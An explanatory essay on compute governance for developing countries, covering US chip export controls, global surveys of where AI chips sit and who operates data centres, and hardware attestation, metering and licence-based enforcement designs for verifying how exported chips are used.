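# Compute governance and chip verification in developing countries

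## AI chips, export controls and the proposal to verify chips regionally

Compute governance means using control over AI chips, or knowledge about them, to shape who develops and uses artificial intelligence and how. "Compute" means the computing power available for AI. Governments already do this, mainly through export controls. The United States decides who abroad may receive the most advanced chips, and a handful of companies design and make nearly all of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes a new arrangement in which developing countries would receive chips with built-in features that let an outside party verify where and how the chips run. Institutions belonging to each region would do the verifying.

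### Chips, data centres and cloud regions

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images on a screen. Drawing an image and running a neural network, the mathematical structure behind most current AI, both require the same simple arithmetic on a great many numbers, and a GPU can do many of these calculations at once. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs around 2010 to 2012. Export controls mainly cover the expensive chips made for data centres. Gaming cards and phone processors can run small models, but regulators mostly do not restrict them.

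To train a model, a computer works through a large body of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together. A single answer takes very little computing, but answering all of a popular model's users generally takes many times as much computing as training did. A health ministry that wants a chatbot for its clinics needs inference and can get by with modest hardware. A government that wants to build its own large model in its own languages needs training, which is much harder.

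Both happen in data centres, buildings that supply computers with electricity, cooling and fast network links. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw. The largest cloud companies' sites typically draw more than 100 megawatts, and developers in Malaysia are now looking for land and power for campuses of several hundred megawatts. Many data centres have few or no AI chips and use their power for websites, payments and stored files. A cloud region is a location where a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs a group of data centres and rents out the machines. A customer can rent from a region on another continent, but this adds some delay and means sending data abroad.

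Anyone who wants to use AI chips must own them or rent time on them. The difference matters because, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whoever physically holds a chip can generally stop others from using it, if need be by unplugging it.

Very few firms operate at the start of the supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most data-centre GPUs. Sastry and colleagues put its share above 90%, based on figures from 2021 to 2023. Nvidia has no chip factories of its own, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Other companies, including Google and China's Huawei, also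 design AI chips, but a newcomer cannot enter the business quickly, however much it spends.

### Why compute attracted regulators

AI needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as the computing power, or compute, that chips provide. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, argued that compute is the easiest of these to regulate because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

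Compute is detectable because large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a lot of power. It is easiest to detect when used for training. A single copy of a finished model can run on a small amount of hardware, so finding every copy would be nearly impossible.

Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object with a finite output. A supplier can withhold it, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user occupies. But once somebody publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

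Compute, unlike talent, is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and rate of communication with its neighbours. Regulators can therefore set numerical limits, as the US export rules do with total processing performance, a measure of speed that officials can add up over all the chips in a data centre.

Sastry and colleagues listed the concentrated supply chain as a fourth property. It strengthens the other three, since a government that wants to know where chips go can start with a few sellers. They argued that a regulator could use these properties to see who is building what, to steer computing power toward particular users, and to enforce rules. Their examples include an international registry of AI chips and redistributing AI development among countries, though they did not all agree on which measures would be desirable. They also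 warned that compute governance could expose private and commercial information and concentrate power, and that better algorithms could weaken it by letting developers do more with fewer chips.

Excludability is the property with the most immediate consequences for a country that makes no chips, because exporters can withhold chips from universities as well as smugglers.

### Export licences and chips already abroad

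An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. The most important licensing office for AI chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. According to BIS, whether a sender needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, the end user and the end use. Many goods covered by the US regulations can be exported without a licence because none of these factors triggers a requirement.

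These regulations also apply outside the United States. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, gives three main ways an item can fall under them. Any item of US origin remains under the regulations wherever it is. A foreign-made product is covered if it contains enough controlled American content, usually more than 25% of its value. A foreign-made product with no American parts can also be covered if its maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. This last route, called the foreign direct product rule, matters greatly for AI chips because TSMC's factories in Taiwan are full of such equipment. The version of the rule for advanced computing covers chips bound for anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that reach when it revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting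 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The regulations still apply after a chip's first delivery. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys Nvidia chips and sells them two years later to a buyer in Indonesia. The shipment is a "reexport", which BIS's *What is a reexport?* defines as sending a covered item from one foreign country to another. If the company instead sells the chips within Malaysia, or keeps them but changes their end use, that is an "in-country transfer". Either step may need a US licence, even though no American is party to it and the chips may never have been in the United States.

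A buyer's ownership can matter as much as its location. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that a buyer needs a licence if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its corporate structure, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies even if the buyer is in a third country.

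The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no police powers in Malaysia, but it can impose civil penalties and bar offenders from receiving American exports. The export ban is probably the stronger threat to a data-centre operator that will want the next generation of chips. BIS may also send officials abroad to check a buyer before it grants a licence, or to check a shipment after arrival. These officials must respect the host country's laws as far as possible, but they answer to the US government. A regional body would take over or share these checks.

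### Gomes's proposal

Gomes is a special adviser in the government of Brazil's Federal District. Most of the April 2026 paper is about whether governments should restrict open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Gomes thinks restriction alone would push users toward smuggled chips, unapproved tools and unsupervised foreign providers, and considers hardware a better place for control. A governed chip would carry a tamper-resistant module that produces attestations. These are statements about the chip's identity or state, signed with a secret key stored in the chip so that others can check them. Export authorities would ease restrictions on manufacturers that build in certified features. An international body would oversee the system, with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

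For the Global South, Gomes adds four components. Pilot programmes, financed by development banks, bilateral agreements or special funds, would subsidise the first governed chips for public services such as health systems, farm advice and education. Regional attestation authorities, under existing organisations such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the South American bloc Mercosur, would verify compliance, handle disputes and adapt standards to local rules. Compliance consortia, modelled on the regional registries that distribute internet addresses, would pool expertise and equipment so that small states need not each build their own. National evaluation capacity would give each country institutions that can test AI models for dangerous behaviour, audit the attestation logs and check that models in use stay within certified limits.

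Gomes describes each component of the regional plan in a single sentence, with no budget, staffing or timetable. Gomes's reason for the plan is that, without regional institutions, verification would be something "the Global South can use but cannot govern".

Gomes also wants the chips to attest to more than an export official strictly needs, including the total computing used in training, the size and type of the model, and the completion of safety tests. The US rules depend on where a chip is, who owns it and whom it serves. A regional body could verify those three facts alone, and this verification most directly affects whether chips arrive.

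### Which countries count as developing

There is no generally agreed definition of a developing country, and Gomes does not define "Global South". Used loosely, the terms usually cover most of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Asia outside its richest economies. China sometimes calls itself a developing country, but the regional proposal has little to do with it because China makes its own AI chips and is the main target of the US controls.

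The remaining group is still very mixed, with Malaysia at one end. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google are driving the next wave of AI computing capacity there. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) cites a forecast that puts Malaysia at the head of a 6-gigawatt pipeline of projects. Since 19 November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia without an American parent company have needed a US licence for advanced chips. Two days later, The Star's *AI economy* (2026) still described data-centre investment in the country as phenomenal, but asked whether it would create the AI economy officials hope for. Some of Malaysia's worries come from this growth. In the southern state of Johor, the centre of the boom, data centres could account for about 40% of electricity demand by 2035, according to an estimate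 by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026). *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar, 2026) describes the country's first protests over a data-centre complex, which also took place in Johor.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also operate or have announced cloud regions in both India and Indonesia, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). When *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) surveyed what the global south could contribute to AI governance, South Africa already had Amazon and Microsoft data centres, but nothing on Malaysia's scale.

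Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins coined the term "Compute Desert" in 2024 for countries where no public cloud region offers GPUs. Gomes cites their count that 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and 30 of those offered GPUs, which leaves more than 150 states without GPUs in a public cloud region. A desert country may still have a few AI chips in a university or a ministry, but it has no data-centre industry to protect and few chips to inspect. It may lack the electricity or money to use more chips before it has trouble getting an export licence. Malaysia and a desert country could therefore belong to the same kind of regional body and want quite different things from it.

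### The argument in four premises

Gomes does not set out the case for regional verification in numbered steps. Put that way, it needs four premises:

1. Developing countries depend, to their cost, on AI infrastructure controlled abroad.
2. Exporters would supply more chips, on better terms, if they could verify the chips' location and use.
3. A regional body could verify in a way that both exporters and its own members trust.
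4. Chips received on these terms would leave a country less dependent than its alternatives would.

If all four are true, a developing country has a good reason to accept governed chips under regional verification. The argument depends on all four. A country that loses nothing by renting from foreign clouds does not need governed chips. If exporters hold chips back for reasons that verification cannot address, such as short supply or leverage in a trade negotiation, even a perfect inspection system would not bring in more chips.

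A regional verification body needs the trust of exporters, or American inspectors will repeat its work. It also needs the trust of its members, who will otherwise see it as a foreign inspectorate based in their region.

The fourth premise depends on how governed chips compare with the alternatives, and the answer may differ from country to country. These alternatives include renting from a foreign cloud, running open-weight models on available hardware, buying Chinese chips, and sharing a pool of compute with neighbours. Somebody abroad may be able to disable a governed chip in a country's own data centre, but a foreign cloud provider can also stop renting chips to that country.

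## How developing countries depend on foreign AI infrastructure

The first premise is that developing countries depend on AI infrastructure controlled abroad, and that this harms them. A country can depend on it in three ways. The chips it uses may be in another country. A foreign company may own and operate them, wherever they are. And a foreign company may have made them and still supply the software, spare parts and replacements that keep them running. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) makes nearly the same distinctions. It proposes judging a country by how much AI compute it has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips are inside.

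### Location, ownership and manufacture

A country can end one of these dependencies and keep the others. For example, a Malaysian firm might rent GPUs in Singapore from an American cloud company. If it switches to the same company's machines in Johor, its data stays in Malaysia, but an American company still runs the service. If it then switches to the AI cloud that the Malaysian group YTL operates in Johor, both the building and the operator are Malaysian. But YTL's cloud runs on Nvidia systems, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, so YTL's next order of chips still depends on an American supplier and probably on an American export licence.

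The mismatch between where companies are based and where their work takes place also appears elsewhere in the supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries' firms and territories were involved in each. Swiss companies were involved in nine, but only one of these activities took place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms were involved in one, while four took place in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that having firms involved or hosting an activity does not by itself give a government control.

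A country can host AI chips and still have little control over them. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), Malaysian trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new export rules because they lacked proper records of who buys the chips. Malaysia therefore asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips into the country.

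Almost every country depends on foreign chipmakers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at over 60%. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips they design themselves, and all three companies are American. China's Huawei is a small alternative so far. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

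Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, concluded that on a strict reading only China is self-sufficient in AI, since even the United States relies on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. The think tank Brookings (2026) likewise found that almost no country could feasibly be independent at every level. Germany and Japan are therefore in much the same position as Kenya in making AI chips. Developing countries differ more from rich ones in how many chips are on their territory and who runs them.

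### The 2023 census of cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), made the first global map of where customers can rent AI chips. They searched the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), listed every cloud region open in October 2023, and recorded which of five Nvidia GPUs customers could rent in each. The A100 (2020) and H100 (2023) were the most useful for training. The V100 (2017) could be too slow for training but was still adequate for inference. No region offered the other two, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

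The 39 countries with cloud regions had 187 regions in total, and 101 of these, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. China had 27 of the regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, together nearly half.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by their best chip. Besides the two superpowers, 15 countries, the Compute North, had A100s or H100s. Of these, only India was outside the usual Global North. Another 13 countries, the Compute South, had only V100s. They included Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, and all but Switzerland belonged to the Global South. All other countries were in the Compute Desert, including nine that had cloud regions without GPUs.

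The categories describe only where rentable chips are located. Taiwan is home to TSMC but was in the Compute South, with a single V100 region. A rich country can leave the Compute Desert quickly if the United States agrees. The United Arab Emirates was in the Desert in 2023, but by mid-2025 it had a preliminary agreement to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Dale.

The census also doesn't measure how many GPUs each region has, so a region with a few dozen counts the same as one with tens of thousands. Cloud companies keep these numbers secret, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would supply them. But the experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more GPUs of any given type, so better data would likely make the gap look wider. The census also left out Google's own AI chips, companies' private clusters and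 government supercomputers.

US export controls explain why China had older chips, but not why Brazil did. New chips may reach the American market first and spread later. Another possibility, raised in the interviews, is that cloud providers put their best chips in the United States because the first large group of companies training big models was there. Developers elsewhere could usually send their training work to American data centres with little loss of performance, so providers had no strong reason to build the same capacity in São Paulo. Distance matters more for inference. For example, the delay makes a voice assistant annoying to use if every reply has to cross an ocean.

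If the second explanation is right, the pattern could last. Cheap electricity is unlikely to change it. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) modelled trade in computing among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price. But the second explanation also makes the dependence look less alarming, because a Brazilian developer without local chips can still train a model in Virginia for as long as the provider and the US government allow it.

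### Newer counts

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the census with nine providers, adding three European ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training. In Africa only South Africa had any, and in South America only Brazil did.

The two censuses do not establish a trend because they may have counted different chips. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a GPU region in 2023 but are missing from the later count. Their best chips were V100s, which the researchers may have stopped counting because of their age. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has since adopted the census method. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that the method still shows which types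 of chip a place has but not how many.

Epoch AI uses customs records to measure how much AI compute goes to each country. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the records capture the chips when they leave. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states as well as every developing country. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News's *US Takes Over 70% of Global AI Compute* (2026).

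These shares correct the impression left by the first census, in which China had more GPU regions than the United States. They also agree with older evidence. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists individual computing clusters that covered only 10–20% of the world's total. Epoch AI calculated from cluster data that about three-quarters of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The American share is probably about right, because two quite different methods put it within a few points. The share of any one African or Latin American country is much less certain.

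Ownership of AI compute is almost as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Many governments have tried to reduce their dependence by getting data centres built at home. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined who operates them. They searched 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked every entry by hand, and found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. For each project, they tried to identify the operator, the company that runs the facility or provides cloud services from it.

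American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share of value was 56%. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5% of the total, though the researchers think this figure is too low because China publishes little. Companies from the host country operated 11%.

Richardson and colleagues weighted by investment because few projects disclose how many chips they have. Investment is a reasonable but crude proxy for chip count, because land and labour cost more in some countries and an ordinary data centre that hosts websites can cost as much as a smaller one full of GPUs. The figures also combine finished data centres with announced ones that may never be built.

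American companies operated between 48% and 84% of the projects in the sample by value. The range is wide because no operator could be identified for 36% of the value. Among projects with a known operator, the American share was about 75%. The sample includes Europe and Japan, so these shares aren't estimates for developing countries, and the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building. American companies accounted for all the value with an identified operator in 26 countries, and Chinese companies did in eight. Chinese companies' projects clustered in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal.

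The operator's nationality matters because more than one country's law can apply to the same machine. The host country has authority over what happens on its territory, but states also claim authority over their own companies abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can obtain a warrant for data that an American company holds, even if the server is in Nairobi. Chinese law may have a similar reach. If a ministry moves its records from Virginia to an American-run data center in its own capital, the records come under its own country's law but remain subject to American law.

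Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim isn't the same as control. Washington's ability to get the data or stop the machines would depend on the company's cooperation, the host country's resistance and any agreements between the two governments. The study counts places where a foreign government has a legal claim, but it doesn't measure how often governments use those claims.

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to customers who worry about depending on foreign infrastructure. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that these products can increase domestic control over computing and data but often change the form of the dependence rather than end it. Even services without an American operator usually run on American hardware. In the 775-project dataset, every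 AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs.

### What the large cloud providers offer in Africa

Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026) checked the public listings of Google, Microsoft and Amazon in November 2026. Google did not offer its TPU AI chips anywhere in Africa. Microsoft had two cloud regions on the continent, both in South Africa, and Amazon had one in Cape Town. A listed region doesn't necessarily offer any particular GPU, and all three companies had their largest fleets outside Africa.

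Africa had about 229 data centres in 2024, with a combined capacity of about 300 megawatts. That is less than 1% of the world's total capacity and about as much as a single campus now planned in Malaysia. South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya had around 40% of the sites.

An African company that needs many GPUs usually rents them in Europe, America or Asia. It then pays for data transfer, waits longer for each reply and has to satisfy privacy rules such as South Africa's, which require safeguards when personal information leaves the country. According to one industry report, a direct connection to a cloud provider through a shared data centre can cut the cost of moving data by as much as 70%, without any new AI chips. Cloud providers attribute the shortage of local capacity to demand that is concentrated elsewhere, heavy power and cooling needs, and complicated regulation.

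### A health service that rents at home

Suppose a national health service uses an AI model to advise nurses in rural clinics. The health ministry has adapted an open-weight model to local languages and treatment guidelines, and it runs on rented Nvidia GPUs in an American company's data centre outside the capital. Several outsiders could withdraw something the service depends on, even though it would look like domestic AI on a map of data centres.

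| Outside party | What it could withdraw | When clinics would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator | The ministry's account, or the whole cloud region | The same day, or after a notice period |
| The US government | Permission for the operator to serve the ministry, or for new chips to enter the country | Quickly if it stops the service, after years if it stops new chips |
| Nvidia | Software updates, repairs and future sales | After months or years |
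| The model's developer | Future versions | Perhaps never |

The most immediate risk is the cloud operator, which could raise prices or close an unprofitable region without any political motive. The ministry can prepare by keeping copies of its model and data, and a few servers of its own to run a smaller version of the model in an emergency. The government could also seize the data center, but it would then have to run the machines without the operator's staff and management software.

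The model's developer has little power here because the weights are open, and it can't take back a file that the ministry has already downloaded. If the model were closed, the ministry could use it only through the developer's service, and the developer would belong next to the cloud operator in the top row.

Replacing the American operator with a local company would end the dependence on a foreign operator, but it might increase the dependence on a foreign government's permission. The new US licence requirement in Malaysia applies to buyers without an American parent company, so under the current rules a local operator there could find it harder to buy the next generation of chips than the American company it replaced.

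### Whether falling prices will end the dependence

This dependence may not matter for long. Computers, mobile phones and solar panels started out expensive and concentrated in rich countries, and AI may follow the same path as they did. Gomes considers this objection and cites figures that support it. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with about 40-fold typical. At that rate, a service that costs a ministry $1 million this year would cost $25,000 next year.

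In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li estimated that the world's chips could do 4.6 times as much work running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, as they could a year earlier. The chips' total computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so each unit of computing power could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work.

Gomes replies that costs are falling most steeply for inference, while training remains expensive and keeps concentrating in a few places. A country that can cheaply use someone else's model still can't train one to suit its own languages and institutions. Cheap inference also changes what a country depends on. If every ministry buys answers from a foreign company because they cost almost nothing, the country no longer needs scarce hardware, but it relies on that company's platform and sends data abroad with every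 question.

A low price doesn't protect a country from a supplier that refuses to sell, but countries don't have to buy cheap inference from foreign platforms. Gomes points out that smaller open-weight models run on ordinary servers and that users can adapt them locally. As models become more efficient, a health service can do more with machines it already owns. Falling prices could then free it from foreign operators for any task that today's models do well enough. Cheaper inference should also bring more suppliers into the market, which would make it easier to leave any one of them.

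Price declines help least with the newest capabilities. The 280-fold fall was for GPT-3.5-level quality, and the best models have improved a great deal since then. A country that needs only last year's capabilities can expect to depend less on foreign infrastructure each year, but falling prices help much less if it needs the best available model or wants to train its own.

### Harm so far

Dependence on foreign infrastructure already causes some problems. Newzroom dot Africa reports that African companies pay more and wait longer for large-scale computing, but it doesn't estimate the total cost. Sanctions have also denied entire countries access. At the time of Lehdonvirta and colleagues' census, none of the six providers offered GPUs in Russia or Iran.

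In May 2025, Malaysia announced a plan to run its national AI system on Huawei servers, then quickly retracted it after US pressure, as Dale recounts. This is good evidence that dependence can limit a government's decisions, but weaker evidence of material harm, since the Huawei servers might have turned out worse than the alternatives.

The most frightening scenario, in which a foreign company or government switches off a hospital system or a tax office, is so far mainly hypothetical. Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that the cloud providers' home states "could in principle" use the companies as geopolitical tools. Richardson and colleagues measure exposure to foreign law, not damage from it. A government may reasonably protect itself against something that has never happened, especially if clinics depend on foreign infrastructure, but how much it should spend depends on how likely the event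 is, which none of these studies estimates.

Dependence also has benefits. A country that rents foreign chips can start using AI without first buying its own, which would soon be out of date. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies and would do better to help businesses adopt the technology.

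The evidence therefore supports the premise well on dependence but only partly on cost. The Malaysian case is the most relevant to regional verification because the pressure came from the state whose permission Malaysia needs for most advanced chips. A Malaysian data centre with a Malaysian operator would have been just as exposed to that pressure.

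## What a governed chip can record, prove and enforce

Whether verification could relieve that kind of pressure depends first on what a government can learn from a chip whose owner it does not trust. A governed chip may record its own use, for instance by counting operations. It may prove a fact about itself to someone who cannot see the chip. In some designs, it may also enforce a rule by slowing down or stopping.

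A chip can record its activity and prove facts about itself without enforcing any rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power use. The chip can also sign statements about its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. But an owner who never asks for such a statement can still use the chip for anything. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that a developer can run other software that produces no trustworthy record. An exporter might notice the missing record and refuse the next shipment, but the chips already delivered would keep working.

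A country that accepts chips which only record and prove gives foreigners information. Accepting chips that also enforce rules is a much larger concession, because it gives someone the power to stop the chips.

### How a chip attests

Attestation is how a chip proves something, and Nvidia already sells chips that do it. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and Nvidia's software. Simplified, it has five steps:

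1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor inside the chip can read it.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed document stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. A chain of further certificates leads up to a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself.
3. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number as a challenge.
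4. The chip computes a short fingerprint of each important piece of its firmware and settings. It puts these fingerprints and the random number into a report and signs it with a key derived from the burned-in secret and the firmware.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the random number, then compares the fingerprints with a list of correct values from Nvidia.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the return of the random number as one of its checks. Without this check, an owner could save one good reply, alter or sell the chip, and replay the old reply for years.

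The verifier has to trust Nvidia in the first two steps and again in the last. If Nvidia kept copies of the secret keys, or certified a fake chip, the signatures would still look valid. Nvidia also supplies the correct values and runs the service that reports whether a certificate has been revoked. A match shows that the chip runs firmware Nvidia approved, but since most of that firmware is secret, outsiders can't easily check what else it does.

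The check can run in Nvidia's cloud or in a local program, according to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the cloud service discloses that the service collects internet addresses and the unique identity of each GPU. Intel runs an attestation service that passes GPU evidence to Nvidia, and warns that customers get no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. A long delay can also make the random number expire. A ministry that relied on this arrangement would depend on another American online service.

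Attestation gives a chip an identity that is hard to fake, but it doesn't establish the chip's location, owner or users, which the US export rules depend on. Other evidence can be attached to that identity, such as an entry in an ownership register or a timed reply that puts an upper limit on the chip's distance.

### Confidential computing

Nvidia developed GPU attestation for confidential computing, which protects customers' data when they rent machines from an operator they don't fully trust. The GPU and the server's main processor form a protected area, and data travel between them encrypted, so the operator's staff cannot read the data. The customer asks for an attestation before sending anything secret. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as the first to offer this on AI accelerators at large scale. The H100 does not encrypt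 its own memory or its links to other GPUs, but the later Blackwell generation protects both.

A regulator could use the same technology with the customer's help. Suppose a health ministry has to show that its model passed a safety test. The ministry and the regulator agree on the test program, the ministry runs it inside the protected area, and the attestation helps show that this program produced the result. The regulator never sees the model's weights. Petrie and Aarne name two companies developing signed records of how a model was trained, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. Proving such things about an ordinary customer's work is harder, and Ansari judges that this use still needs research.

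Part of the reason for that rating is out of date. In April 2026, Ansari said the central limitation was the lack of support for several GPUs at once. Two months later, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) described Blackwell B300 machines that can protect groups of two, four or eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Protection reduced speed by about 1–3% for inference and 10–13% for training. The loss was 30–40% when software was badly configured, so a small institution without specialist staff might lose much more speed than the lower figures suggest.

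Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, did not measure workloads spread over several servers, so their results are weak evidence about training a leading model. A clinic chatbot that fits on one server is a much easier case.

### Counting operations

Metering means counting the work a chip does, usually in arithmetic operations. A regulator could add up the counts from every chip in a training run and compare the total with a legal threshold.

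The cheapest approach would adapt the counters already in chips such as the H100. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and software can reach them through the firmware. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's profiling tools switch off their GPU tracing in confidential mode to stop protected data leaking, so a regulator's meter would probably need its own protected route to the counters.

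Another design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Ansari estimates 10,000 circuits with up to 40,000 transistors each, for a total of up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 would be too few once the circuits included defences against physical attack. The meter could also go in a separate processor next to the AI chip.

Using chips to record, prove and enforce for governance is still only a set of proposals. Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip meter that regulators could rely on. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. These measurements can help identify what sort of work the chip is doing, but they are only indirect evidence of how many operations it performed.

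Attestation can show that a model used a certain amount of computing, but not whether the result was harmful, as *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out. Many export officials care about that harm, and even a perfect meter would not record it. A program that searches for flaws in a bank's software does the same arithmetic whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Licences that run out

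Enforcement designs mostly rely on an operating licence, a signed file that lets a chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version in which a regulator signs a message containing an allowance. The chip checks the signature, tracks its work and halts when the allowance runs out.

All of this happens inside the chip, so the owner needs no internet connection between renewals, and somebody could bring the next licence on a memory stick. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise proposes that people could handle renewals where a digital check-in is impossible.

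Designers prefer an expiring licence to a remote "off" command because the command may never reach the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) explains that nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. A chip with an expiring licence needs no signal to shut down, because it stops unless somebody renews the licence. However, an honest owner who misses a renewal also loses use of the chip.

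Ansari describes a milder proposal from the research organisation RAND, in which an expired licence cuts a GPU to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells a comparable product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features under licence, but regulator-controlled licences for AI chips still exist only as designs.

### The FlexHEG design

FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", combines recording, proof and optional enforcement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". All data going in and out would pass through this processor. It could sign a claim such as "this model took fewer than a given number of operations to train" without revealing the model or the exact number.

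If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and perhaps destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne explain that the enclosure's strength should depend on its purpose. If the aim is only to verify, a seal that shows tampering may be enough, because an inspector can find the damage later. Enforcement needs an immediate response, because otherwise an owner could break the seal, remove the restriction and keep using the chip.

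The rules would be software, and different parties could hold the right to change them, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. For example, five neighbouring states could each hold a signing key, and the processor would accept a new rule only if at least three of them signed it. No single member could then tighten the rules for the others. A quorum doesn't guarantee a region any influence, though, because large chip-producing states could hold all five keys. Petrie and colleagues also suggest mandatory updates, perhaps every three months, without which the chip would stop working.

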